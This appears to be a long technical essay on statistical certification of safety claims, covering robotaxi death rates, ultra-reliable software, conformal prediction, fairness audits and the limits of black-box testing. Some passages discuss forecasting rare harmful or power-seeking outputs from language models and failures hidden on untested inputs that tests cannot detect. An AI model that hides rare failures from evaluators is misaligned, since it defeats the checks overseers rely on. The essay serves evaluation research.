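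Waymo also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes in the role of the driver who started the crash, and 82% in the role of the other driver. Because the reconstructions only cover crashes that human drivers had, they can't reveal whether the software would crash in ways that human drivers never did.

### What the mileage figures assume

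Waymo's miles are not a random sample, because passengers decide where the cars go. The calculations above therefore need several modelling assumptions that may not hold. The chatbot test did not need them, because the regulator drew the prompts at random.

One assumption is that crashes are independent, but the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so a situation that causes one to fail is likely to cause others to fail. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into the same construction closure on a Californian freeway on 5 November 2026. Nobody was hurt, but fatal errors could cluster in the same way. If deaths came in groups of three, a fleet with exactly the human death rate would have a 37% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, compared with 5% if deaths were independent.

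The comparison also assumes that the human benchmark is fair. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, warns against comparing driving in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, whose own rate is about 23. Waymo's record covers only surface streets in five metropolitan areas, and Quartz (2026) reports that its cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo advises against using a national average, since its human benchmark for injury crashes ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

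The comparison also depends on what is counted. The website Driverless Future objected that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes lowers the human rate and raises the required mileage to about 290 million. But American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, and Waymo counts a crash whenever one of its cars is involved. A fair benchmark must therefore count the human-driven vehicles in crashes, which raises the human rate again. These corrections make little difference when the gap is fivefold, as with injuries, but they could change the result of a comparison between 1.10 and 1.09.

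The calculation holds for the average crash rate over the miles already driven even though the rate varies with the hour, the weather and the street, because independent Poisson counts with different rates add up to another Poisson count. Applying the result to the cars now on the road also requires that the rate has not risen, and a software update can change it.

### What an update does to the evidence

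Suppose a fleet drives 250 million miles without a death, installs new software and drives another 25 million miles without one. The total reaches RAND's 275 million. But if the update made the cars as deadly as human drivers, they would still have a 76% chance of completing the last 25 million miles without a death, and if it made them five times as deadly, a 26% chance. A regulator who certified the new software on the combined record would be using a test with a level of 76% rather than 5%.

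Real fleets change at least this often. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) sorts 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026 into three software versions, over an estimated 116 million miles. If each version drove a third of that distance and killed nobody, the upper bound on its death rate would be 7.7 per 100 million miles, seven times the human rate. The hardware changes too. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it had begun testing its sixth-generation system on a new model of car. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, cautions that such changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions.

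After a software update, Waymo could rebuild its evidence on injuries quickly. At the rates in Waymo's record, a new version would need only about three million miles to show that it causes fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The test would allow five such crashes, and the new version would pass 98% of the time. Since Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, this might take a week or two. Rebuilding the evidence on deaths would take years, which is longer than the time between updates.

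Waymo pools the versions because splitting the miles would reduce statistical power, and because its analysis measures the overall effect of its technology. This is reasonable for assessing past performance. Applying the pooled bound to the current version requires the assumption that no update has made the cars more dangerous, so that the latest version is no worse than the average. For new releases, Waymo relies instead on a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that it prepares before deployment.

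### One failure in a billion hours

No fleet could come close to demonstrating that software meets aviation's limit of one critical failure in a billion hours. A test that allows no failures would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on a single computer. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 34 years, during which nobody could change the software.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no statistical method overcomes this problem. One popular idea was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and to combine the outputs by vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they fail together in one hour in 10 billion. Engineers could then test each version for a few hundred thousand hours and multiply the two failure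 rates to estimate how often both fail together.

The multiplication is valid only if the two versions fail independently. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In a 1980s experiment with 27 versions of one program, Knight and Leveson had already found far more joint failures than they would have seen if the versions had failed independently. If the two versions share a fault that appears once in 10 million hours, the pair fails 1,000 times as often as the calculation implies. To rule out such faults by testing, engineers would have to test the pair for as long as they would a single program.

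Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Bayesian methods begin with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believes before testing, and update it with the results. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing survives another *s* hours with probability

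t/(t + s).

After a thousand hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another thousand without one is one half. An even chance of running a billion hours without a failure requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. An assessor can justify better odds only by starting with strong confidence in the software, which has to come from something other than the test. Aviation authorities approve critical software largely by examining how its engineers specified, wrote and checked it.

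### Starting from a prior belief

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to use such confidence without requiring the assessor to specify a full prior distribution. The assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied it to RAND's problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

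Suppose an assessor has confidence θ, before any driving, that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate *h*. The least favourable prior puts probability θ on exactly *h*/10 and all the rest just above *h*, where an unsafe car is most likely to escape notice. After *t* miles without a death, the odds that the car is safer than human drivers are at least

θ/(1 − θ) × e^(0.9ht).

For the assessor to become 95% confident, these odds must reach 19 to 1:

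| Confidence before driving | Miles needed without a death | Chance that a car at the human death rate gets that far |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million | 0.3% |
| 50% | 300 million | 4% |
| 90% | 76 million | 44% |

A confident assessor needs about a quarter of RAND's mileage, and a sceptical one needs almost twice as much. But at 76 million miles the procedure's level as a hypothesis test is 44% (last column), because prior belief has replaced the missing miles. If assessors are 90% confident in the safety of a group of cars but only half are that safe, up to a third of the certificates will be wrong, even if the least favourable prior is chosen carefully. For aircraft software, the result depends almost entirely on the prior. An assessor who is 90% sure that a program is perfect still needs about 750 million hours of testing to become 95% sure that it meets the target, while one who is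 already 95% sure needs no test at all.

The method is more useful for smaller claims. In *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) consider whether a system will get through its next period of use, so that an operator can expand a fleet in stages. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car's fatal-crash rate is practically zero. Once the fleet has driven any distance without a fatal crash, the chance that it will drive the same distance again without one is at least 97%, whatever the rate is if the assessor is wrong. A rate high enough to threaten the next stretch would probably have caused a crash in the last one. The argument still depends on the 90% and on the car and its surroundings staying the same, but it doesn't require knowing the death rate to within one in a hundred million.

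### Extrapolating from the worst scores

Language models give testers information that cars do not. A tester who can see a model's output probabilities can calculate how likely a prompt is to produce a particular harmful answer, even if that likelihood is one in a million and the answer never appears. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures among far more prompts than they had tested.

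The method relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. It converts each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly along a straight line. The method fits this line to the highest scores and extends it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

For example, suppose that among 1,000 prompts the tenth-highest probability of a harmful answer is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, for a tenfold drop in the share of prompts. If it keeps shrinking at this rate, the worst of a million prompts will produce the harmful answer about 6.5% of the time. This forecast is sensitive to the few scores it is based on. If the highest probability had been 10^(−4.5), the forecast would have been 1.3%.

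Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on sets of prompts up to 1,000 times larger than those used to fit them. For dangerous chemical information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. For behaviours such as seeking power, the average error was 0.05 on a probability scale, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. Developers could use forecasts this accurate to decide where to look for problems before a launch. A certificate, however, would need a limit on how often the forecasts are too low, and good average accuracy on past sets of prompts does not establish that limit.

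The method assumes that the worst prompts in deployment lie on the same line as the worst ones in the test, which may not be true. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the model comply every time. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing all such prompts, and the line through its scores would then be the same as if they did not exist. A million prompts from users would include about ten of them.

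Without the line, the tester can conclude from the 1,000 probabilities only that, at 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of prompts have a higher probability of harm than the worst one tested. Since the model might always fail on those prompts, the tester can't certify an overall failure rate below about 0.3%, which is no better than the limit from 1,000 ordinary answers without a failure.

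## Guarantees for every group or every person

A model can meet its target on average while failing one group badly. Suppose a regulator has certified that a medical model misreads fewer than 1% of scans. If the model misreads 15% of scans from a group that makes up 5% of patients, and 0.2% of everyone else's, its overall failure rate is 0.94%, so the certificate is still true. The regulator may want a guarantee for each group or each patient. For groups named in advance, the count test can provide one if the tester collects enough cases. For individuals described by continuous measurements, such as weight or blood pressure, distribution-free guarantees are possible only in a form too weak to be useful.

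### Twenty named groups

Suppose the regulator names 20 groups before testing and wants to certify that the failure rate is below 1% in each. The tester draws 299 random patients from each group and issues the certificate only if the model makes no mistakes in any group. As with the ten dangerous capabilities, a single certificate for all the groups needs no correction for multiple tests, because the null hypothesis is that at least one group is unsafe. The groups can overlap, so one patient may count towards several of them.

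Berger (1982), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, studied this method for products that must meet several standards at once. He proved that its maximum chance of accepting a bad product is exactly the permitted limit. He also proved that it minimises the chance of rejecting a good product, however good the product is, among rules that stay within that limit and never reject a product because its results improved. If such a rule ever certified a model with one failure in group 7, it would also have to certify a model with one failure in group 7 and none elsewhere. A model that fails on 1% of group 7 and never on anyone else would then pass about 20% of the time, far above the permitted 5%. Every valid non-randomized rule of this kind must therefore require zero failures in every group.

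The cost is power. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% in every group has a 74% chance of passing each test but almost no chance of passing all 20. Allowing a few failures in larger samples helps a great deal:

| Failures allowed per group | Patients per group | Chance of passing one group's test | Chance of passing all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 18% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 59% |
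| 3 | 773 | 99% | 85% |

The last design needs 15,460 patients in total. If one group makes up only 1% of patients, the tester should sample it directly, because finding 773 of its members among random patients would take about 77,000 draws.

A regulator that issues a separate certificate for each group needs to correct for the number of tests. If all 20 groups were exactly at the limit, 299-patient tests would produce at least one false certificate 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduces each test's level to 0.25%, which requires 597 patients per group without a failure. The same problem arises when a regulator tests 20 groups for evidence of harm and accuses the developer if any test finds it. If the regulator chooses the groups after looking at the results, it loses the protection that naming them in advance would have given. This is a problem of adaptive auditing.

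### A range for each prediction

Many medical models predict a number, and a doctor needs to know how far to trust it. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to expect a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg. A guarantee for this range concerns its coverage, the probability that it contains the patient's actual outcome.

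Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed in the 1990s, provides such ranges for any model. In the simplest version, the tester sets aside 99 random patients not used in training and ranks the model's errors on them. Suppose the 95th smallest error is 8 mmHg. If the model predicts that a new patient's blood pressure will fall by 12, the range is 4 to 20. Because the new patient comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, however bad the model and whatever the distribution of outcomes.

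*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) explains that conformal prediction is closely related to hypothesis testing. For each possible outcome, the tester adds the new patient to the data with that outcome filled in, and tests the null hypothesis that the patients are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The range contains every outcome that this test does not reject. Every method with 95% coverage for all exchangeable data is a form of conformal prediction. The paper also uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma to show which form gives the shortest ranges on average for a particular population. That form ranks outcomes by how probable they are for someone with the patient's features, so the tester would have to know or estimate those probabilities. A bad estimate makes the ranges longer but does not affect the coverage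 guarantee.

The 95% is an average over patients, so it may not hold for a particular group. Barber and colleagues point out that the ranges a doctor gives could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. If patients under 25 were 5% of the total and the ranges were always right for everyone else, the average would still be 95%.

### Why no useful guarantee covers each person

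A stronger guarantee would give every patient a 95% chance of a correct range, whatever their age, history and symptoms. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that a distribution-free method can achieve this only with ranges that are infinitely long on average, unless some exact combination of features has a positive probability of recurring.

The proof depends on the fact that no exact value of a continuous feature appears twice. Tibshirani and colleagues give a short version. Suppose for now that blood pressure can change by at most 50 mmHg in either direction. A hypothetical second population is identical to the real one, except that for people with exactly the features *x*, every change from −50 to +50 is equally likely. Nobody in the data has exactly these features, so the data have the same distribution in both populations, and so does the range that the method reports for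 *x*. In the second population, that range has a 95% chance of being right only if its average width is at least 95 of the 100 possible mmHg. Its average width must therefore be just as large in the real population.

A doctor could do as well by ignoring the data and reporting "anywhere from −50 to +50" 95% of the time and an empty range otherwise. If outcomes have no limits, the same argument with ever wider intervals shows that the average length is infinite. In terms of the general condition for a nontrivial test, the two populations are at distance zero. For the same reason, no test can certify a low failure rate for each patient. A model that fails only on people with exactly the features *x* would pass every test that a perfect model passes.

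Real records are rounded, so combinations of features can recur, but too rarely to help much. Ten features with ten values each make ten billion combinations. If a combination has a one in ten billion chance of describing a random patient, the chance that it appears among 10,000 patients is at most one in a million. For a patient with that combination, the minimum average width then falls from 95 mmHg by at most 0.0001 mmHg.

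The tester needs to assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, so that neighbours can stand in for the missing matches. Doctors routinely make this assumption, and it is often reasonable. But it is a modelling assumption that may not hold, and no sample can rule out an exception at a point where the sample has no patients.

Protecting every sizeable subgroup is a weaker goal than protecting every person. Barber and colleagues considered a guarantee of 95% coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients, however anyone defines it. A crude way to achieve this is to use ranges with 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in a single subgroup of that size, its miss rate would be at most 0.5% divided by 10%, or 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do essentially better. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges must be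 at least 43% longer than ordinary 95% ranges, or at least 78% longer to protect every subgroup that makes up at least 1% of patients.

Failure rates behave in the same way. If a patient's features determine whether the model fails, there is always a subgroup of 10% of patients that contains as many of the failures as will fit. Certifying a failure rate below 1% in every such subgroup therefore means certifying a rate below 0.1% overall, which takes 2,995 patients without a failure. A regulator who cannot decide which subgroups matter can still get a guarantee, but it takes about ten times as many patients as certifying a rate below 1% overall.

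A doctor may also want to know how much a treatment will help a particular patient compared with no treatment. *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) proves a similar result for this difference, even if every patient had a reasonable chance of receiving either option. As the data grow, the ranges produced by a method that stays valid for all such populations must include any given number with a probability of at least 95%, so they become arbitrarily long.

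### What the compromises give up

Much recent research is on guarantees that are stronger than "on average" but weaker than "for each person". The simplest approach is to rank the errors separately within each named group. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) gives a formula for how far the worst group's coverage falls below the target if the tester pools the groups instead: the other patients' share of the population multiplied by the gap in coverage between them and the worst group. If the target is 95%, the group makes up 10% of patients and the gap is 20 percentage points, coverage is 77% in that group and 97% elsewhere. Separate ranking gives every group 95% coverage, but each group needs at least 19 patients to produce a finite 95% range, and far more for a stable one. The hospital also has to know which group a new patient belongs to. The paper discusses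 the ethics of inferring a protected attribute, such as race, when nobody has recorded it.

Patients belong to many groups at once, such as women, people over 65 and people with diabetes. The method in Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handles any finite list of overlapping groups by letting the width of the range depend on which of them a patient belongs to. A randomized version has exactly 95% coverage in every group. Without randomization, coverage is at least 95% and exceeds it by at most

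(number of groups) / ((*n* + 1) × the group's share of patients),

where *n* is the number of patients set aside. With 20 groups and 9,999 patients, coverage in a group with a 10% share lies between 95% and 97%. For a group with a 1% share, the upper limit is above 100%, so nothing in the theorem prevents the ranges from being uselessly wide. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that the ranges did come out much larger than optimal in its experiments, and the method needs a fresh calculation for every patient.

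Barber and colleagues relate the difficulty to the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of the family of groups, the same measure of complexity that determines when a tester can compare two models. If the dimension is small compared with the number of patients in the smallest protected group, useful ranges exist. If it is more than about twice the number of patients in the data, the crude solution is again the best available, at least among methods that must work for all exchangeable data. The family of groups of the form "everyone within a given distance of some patient" has a dimension only one more than the number of features. This makes such groups an attractive way to define similar patients, though somebody has to decide how to combine differences in, say, age and blood pressure into a single distance.

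Other compromises change what counts as a group:

- *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows overlapping groups that depend on the outcome as well as the features. A hospital could ask for coverage among patients over 65 who turn out to have cancer, which it may care about more than coverage among all patients over 65.
- *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a second model to score how reliable the first is on each case, and guarantees coverage above and below chosen scores. This replaces a patient's many features with a single number. But two very different patients can have the same score, and the guarantee holds only for their average.
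- Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, limit the size of the miss rate as a function of the features, after averaging it over nearby patients. If the root mean square of these local miss rates is 5%, at most 1% of neighbourhoods can have a miss rate of 50% or more. An ordinary average of 5% would allow 10% of them to be that bad. Nobody learns which neighbourhoods are the bad ones.

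None of these methods gives a guarantee for an individual patient. *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026) extends the research to clustered data and networks, and it also starts from the premise that exact coverage for each individual is impossible without assumptions.

### Equal treatment as a hypothesis

A regulator of lending may care less about a model's errors than about whether it treats groups equally. The simplest test of equal treatment compares approval rates, but an auditor can easily choose the wrong null hypothesis. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a null hypothesis of no disparity, and the auditor issues a "certificate of fairness" when the data fail to reject it. As in the reversed chatbot test, less data makes a pass more likely. Suppose a model approves 60% of applicants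 overall but only 50% in one group. This test would certify the model 79% of the time with 25 applicants from that group, and about 11% of the time with 250.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) replaces exact equality with a tolerance. Its null hypothesis is that the disparity lies within the tolerance, so rejecting it certifies a violation. In large samples, a lender within the tolerance has at most a 5% chance of being falsely accused. Certifying fairness requires the opposite null, for example that the group's approval rate is at least 5 percentage points below the overall rate. A lender that approves 60% of both the group and the whole population would then need about 600 applicants from the group to have an 80% chance of being certified.

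Lenders often reply that groups differ in their qualifications, and that equal treatment instead means that the decision does not depend on the group once an applicant's qualifications are fixed. Statisticians call this conditional independence. If qualifications take only a few values, such as five credit grades, the tester can compare the groups within each grade. But Shah and Peters (2019) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that when qualifications are continuous, no valid test of conditional independence has more power than its level against any alternative. This holds at every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

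Their null hypothesis is conditional independence, so a rejection would show that a lender is unfair. The proof starts with an unfair lender that some test would catch and constructs a fair one that looks the same. Take each applicant's credit score, cut it off after many decimal places, and append a digit that encodes the applicant's group. An applicant in group 1 with a score of 612.4837 now has 612.48371. The change is too small to affect the test's result, except in rare borderline cases. But anyone who knows the new score exactly also knows the group, so the group adds no information about the decision once the score is fixed. By the definition, the second lender is fair. The test accuses it almost as often as it accuses the first, and by hiding the group in later and later digits, Shah and Peters can make the difference as small as they like. (Complicated rejection regions take more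 work, because the new scores must not land in awkward places.)

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of such a hidden link. Two measurements each consist of random noise plus the thirtieth decimal digit of a third measurement. They have a correlation of about 0.89 and both seem unrelated to the third, but they are independent once the third is known exactly.

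Shah and Peters also show that some unfair lenders are at a total variation distance of at least 1/24 from every fair one. A tester could distinguish such a lender from any single fair lender, given enough data, but not from a mixture of all of them.

Reversing the hypotheses to certify fairness does not solve the problem. Suppose a fair lender approves half its applicants at random, whatever their score. An unfair lender could approve everyone from one group and nobody from the other at each exact score, with the favoured group switching back and forth in an extremely fine, unknown pattern. If no two applicants have nearly the same score, every decision looks like a coin toss, and a lottery over all such patterns reproduces the fair lender's records. No valid test can therefore certify this fair lender more often than its level, even though the unfair one discriminates as strongly as possible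 at every score. (A lender that commits to a fixed rule, such as approving every score above 650, is in a better position. If 299 random decisions all follow the rule, a tester can certify that fewer than 1% depart from it.)

### Assumptions and experiments that restore power

Both constructions need decisions or group membership to vary wildly between almost identical scores. If the tester assumes that they vary smoothly, a useful test exists. Shah and Peters' generalised covariance measure predicts each applicant's group and decision from their qualifications, then multiplies the two prediction errors. The test statistic is

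√*n* × (average product) / (standard deviation of the products).

If the lender is fair and the predictions are good enough, this statistic follows a standard bell curve in large samples. If the average product among 2,500 applicants is −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the statistic is −4, which is strong evidence against fairness. When the groups are equally common at every qualification level, an average product of −0.02 corresponds to an average approval gap of 8 percentage points between equally qualified applicants.

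"Good enough" means that the mean squared errors of the two predictions, multiplied together, shrink faster than 1/*n*. With a single credit score, it is enough that neither the approval rate nor the group's share changes faster than some fixed rate as the score rises. The requirement is harder to meet with more qualifications. Under Shah and Peters' condition, at least one of the two relationships must have roughly half as many derivatives as there are qualifications, so about five for ten qualifications. The test can also miss discrimination, because the products can average zero if a lender favours a group among strong applicants and disfavours it equally among weak ones.

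Practical tests often give false alarms, which He and colleagues trace to errors in the predictions. They study a kernel-based test that is related to the covariance measure but more flexible. With perfect predictions, it would be valid at every sample size. In practice, settings that made the test more sensitive also tended to produce more false alarms. A failure to reject does not establish fairness here either. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025), which examines a famous case of possible sex bias in university admissions, calls fairness "undecidable" when its test does not reject conditional independence.

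A tester who can query the model directly can avoid the smoothness assumption. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence is testable if the tester knows how group membership depends on qualifications. Nobody knows this for records of past loans, but a tester who writes fictitious applications can assign the group in each one by tossing a coin. The test then relies on an assumption about sampling instead of a modelling assumption that might be false.

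The tester can also submit each application twice, changing only the stated group. If the decision does not change for any of 299 random applications, the count test certifies that changing the stated group alters the decision for fewer than 1% of applications. This works with continuous qualifications because the tester has created the exact matches that past records lack. The test covers only the information the tester changed, so a model that ignores the stated group but marks down certain postcodes would pass. The regulator would have to decide whether a postcode counts as a qualification.

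## Claims that a model never fails

Some claims allow no failures, such as the claim that a model adds any two numbers correctly or never gives a forbidden answer. Random tests can show that failures are rare but not that there are none, because the model may fail on untested inputs. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) proved in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that a tester can estimate a model's average performance in many settings at once, sometimes with few tests and without knowing anything about the model. But even an enormous number of tests may be too few to establish exact correctness, however simple the model is.

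### Averages over several environments

Suppose 20 customers use the same arithmetic model, and a regulator wants to know the model's failure rate for each customer to within a margin ε. Each customer sends its own mix of questions, which Wu and colleagues call an environment, and the tester knows all the mixes.

If the customers' questions have nothing in common, the number of tests must grow in proportion to *m*/ε², where *m* is the number of environments. To prove this, Wu and colleagues let each environment consist of a single question. For each question, a coin toss decides whether the model's failure rate is slightly above or slightly below one half. No matter how the tester divides *n* tests among the questions, at least one question receives no more than *n*/*m* of them on average, and distinguishing the two rates takes about 1/ε² tests. Estimating only the worst customer's failure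 rate does not reduce the number of tests needed, because any of the *m* customers could be the worst.

When the environments overlap, the customers can share tests. The tester draws every question from one distribution *q* and reweights the results. A failure on question *z* counts p(z)/q(z) times towards the failure rate in an environment with distribution *p*. The weighted failures have the right average, but large weights make the estimate noisy. The chi-squared divergence measures this problem:

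χ²(p, q) = average of (p(z)/q(z) − 1)² over questions drawn from *q*.

The divergence between *p* and *q* is zero if they are the same. The chi-squared radius, V, is the smallest value, over all choices of *q*, of the largest divergence between *q* and any of the environments.

For example, suppose each of the 20 customers takes 90% of its questions from a common pool and 10% from a private one. The best *q* takes about two-thirds of the test questions from the common pool and divides the rest equally among the private pools. A failure on a common question counts as 1.35 failures for every customer, while one on a private question counts as six failures for its own customer and none for the others. The radius is 0.8. It would be 6.5 if each customer took only half of its questions from the common pool, and 19 if each took none.

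To limit the effect of a few heavily weighted failures, the tester divides the results into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of these averages. Wu and colleagues proved that all *m* estimates are then within ε of the true rates, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of tests is of the order of

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε².

Testing each environment separately gives the same formula with *m* in place of 1 + V. For the 20 customers with a 90% common pool, sharing tests cuts this factor elevenfold, from 20 to 1.8. The guarantee holds for any model, so the regulator can certify the model for every customer whose estimated failure rate is at least ε below the limit.

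The lower bounds nearly match this result. Some sets of *m* environments require about log(m)/ε² tests even though their radius is at most 1. A tester who draws questions from a fixed distribution also needs a number of tests that grows in proportion to (1 + V)/ε², provided no environment depends too heavily on questions that the tester almost never draws. A similar bound holds for testers who choose each question after seeing the earlier answers.

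Nobody knows whether this condition is necessary, but without it the radius can make the problem look harder than it is. Suppose certain questions make up 1% of one customer's traffic but only one in a million test questions. They add about 100 to the divergence but can change that customer's failure rate by at most one percentage point, so a tester with a margin of ten points could ignore them.

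The method can cover infinitely many environments if each is close to one on a finite list. For example, suppose each question is a string of *k* random binary digits, and environments differ only in how common 1s are. The number of tests then grows roughly as √k/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor.

### A few failing inputs among a trillion

Suppose the developer claims that the model correctly adds any two whole numbers below 2^20 (about a million). Two such numbers take up 40 bits, so there are 2^40 possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion. The tester wants to know how many of them the model gets wrong.

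Wu and colleagues proved that a tester needs an enormous number of queries to reliably count the failing inputs to within a margin *M*. In their proof, they put the inputs in numerical order, pick a random run of 2*M* + 1 consecutive ones, and toss a coin to decide whether the model is perfect or fails on exactly this run.

Consider the inputs a tester would query if every answer turned out to be correct. If there are *T* of them and inputs have *n* bits, the chance that any falls in the run is at most

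T × (2M + 1) / 2^n.

Suppose the tester has at most a one-quarter chance of seeing a wrong answer from the model that fails. Then at least three-quarters of the time, the tester sees only correct answers from either model and must report the same count for both. The true counts are 0 and 2*M* + 1, and no number is within *M* of both, so the tester is wrong at least 3/8 of the time. Every strategy, including random and adaptive ones, therefore fails at least that often on some model.

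For 40-bit inputs and a margin of 100, the run contains 201 inputs and *T* can be as large as 2^38/201, or about 1.4 billion. That many queries would probably not reveal an error in a model that is wrong only when the first number is 523,411 and the second is from 70,000 to 70,200.

The same argument limits certificates. Suppose a test at the 5% level has the null hypothesis that at least 201 inputs fail. After 1.4 billion queries, a model with a random run of failures is still certified at least three-quarters as often as a perfect model, so the perfect model is certified at most 6.7% of the time. If the null hypothesis also includes models with a single failing input, the tester must query 95% of all inputs before a perfect model can be certain to pass. However, after 1.4 billion random queries without a failure, the count test can certify that fewer than about 2,400 inputs fail.

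Knowing that the model is simple doesn't help. To fail on a run of consecutive inputs, a circuit only needs to check whether the input lies within a range, which takes about a hundred logic gates. Recording where the run starts takes only 40 bits, yet more than a billion queries will usually miss the run. Wu and colleagues proved their result for circuits and expect similar results to hold for neural networks.

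A tester could try every 40-bit input. This would take 13 days at a million queries a second, or 35 years at a thousand a second, which is a more plausible speed for a language model. Each additional bit doubles the time.

A few tests are also enough for some systems. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, each of which takes a fixed selection of the input bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are ones. Suppose the tester knows that a system computes some parity function, but not whether it uses the right selection of bits. If it uses the wrong one, at least one bit belongs to only one of the two selections, the system's or the correct one. Flipping that bit changes either the system's answer or the correct answer, but not both. The inputs therefore form pairs in which the system is right on one and wrong on the other, so it fails on exactly half of all inputs. It would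 pass five random tests only 3% of the time, so five correct answers certify the system on all 1.1 trillion inputs.

Five tests can certify so much only because the tester assumes that the system computes a parity function, so that one mistake would imply half a trillion others. The tests do not support this assumption, because a system that computes the right parity function except on a run of 201 inputs would almost certainly pass them too. The tester would have to justify the assumption from the system's design.

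### Requirements that tests can refute or verify

The discussion so far applies to models that always give the same answer to the same input. But language models usually choose their answers partly at random, so even testing every input can't show that a model never gives a forbidden answer.

Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) worked out in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* which requirements black-box tests can settle with certainty. They distinguish prohibitions, which rule out behaviours such as giving a forbidden answer, from obligations, which demand behaviours such as being able to answer in French. A system can't break a prohibition by doing less, or an obligation by doing more.

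They proved that tests can refute prohibitions but not verify them, and that only obligations can be verified by tests, which can never refute them. The proof imagines a system capable of every possible behaviour. Whatever the tester observes, this system could have produced it. Since the system meets every obligation, no observation can refute one. Since it also violates every prohibition, no observation can verify one. (The proof sets aside trivial requirements, which every system meets or none does.)

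The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, because programs have too many inputs to test. Torabi Dashti and Basin show that this limit holds even for infinitely many tests, since a system that behaves randomly might still do something new on an input the tester has already tried. They also point out that testing can sometimes prove a system correct. For example, if a toy fortune-telling ball must be able to answer "ask again later", seeing that answer once is enough.

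In this terminology, "the model can break into this computer" is an obligation, even though nobody wants the model to meet it. One success verifies the claim, but failed attempts can't refute it, however many there are. The claim that a model adds correctly on every input combines an obligation to give the right sum with a prohibition on giving any other. It can be refuted by a single wrong sum but not verified by any series of correct sums.

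Tests can neither refute nor verify some requirements. One example from Torabi Dashti and Basin is a privacy rule that every output must be possible for at least two different inputs, so that nobody can work out the input from the output. A tester who has seen an output from only one input can't refute the rule, because another input might still produce that output. The tester can't verify the rule either, because a later output might break it even if every output so far meets it.

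Most software testers assume that the system is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. If so, one test shows what the system does on that input. But determinism is itself a prohibition, because it forbids a different output for the same input, so black-box tests can't verify it. Torabi Dashti and Basin contrast a coffee machine, which is faulty if it takes a coin and gives no coffee, with a slot machine, which may be working properly when it doesn't pay out. A language model that samples its answers is more like the slot machine.

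Their theory leaves out probabilistic guarantees, such as the count test's.

### The argument that nobody can certify alignment

In March 2026, the independent researcher Agarwal argued in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* that a procedure for certifying AI systems as aligned can have any two of three properties, but not all three. The properties are soundness, generality and tractability. An aligned system reliably pursues the goals people intended. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system. A general one certifies every aligned system, and its certificates cover every possible input. A tractable one has a running time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

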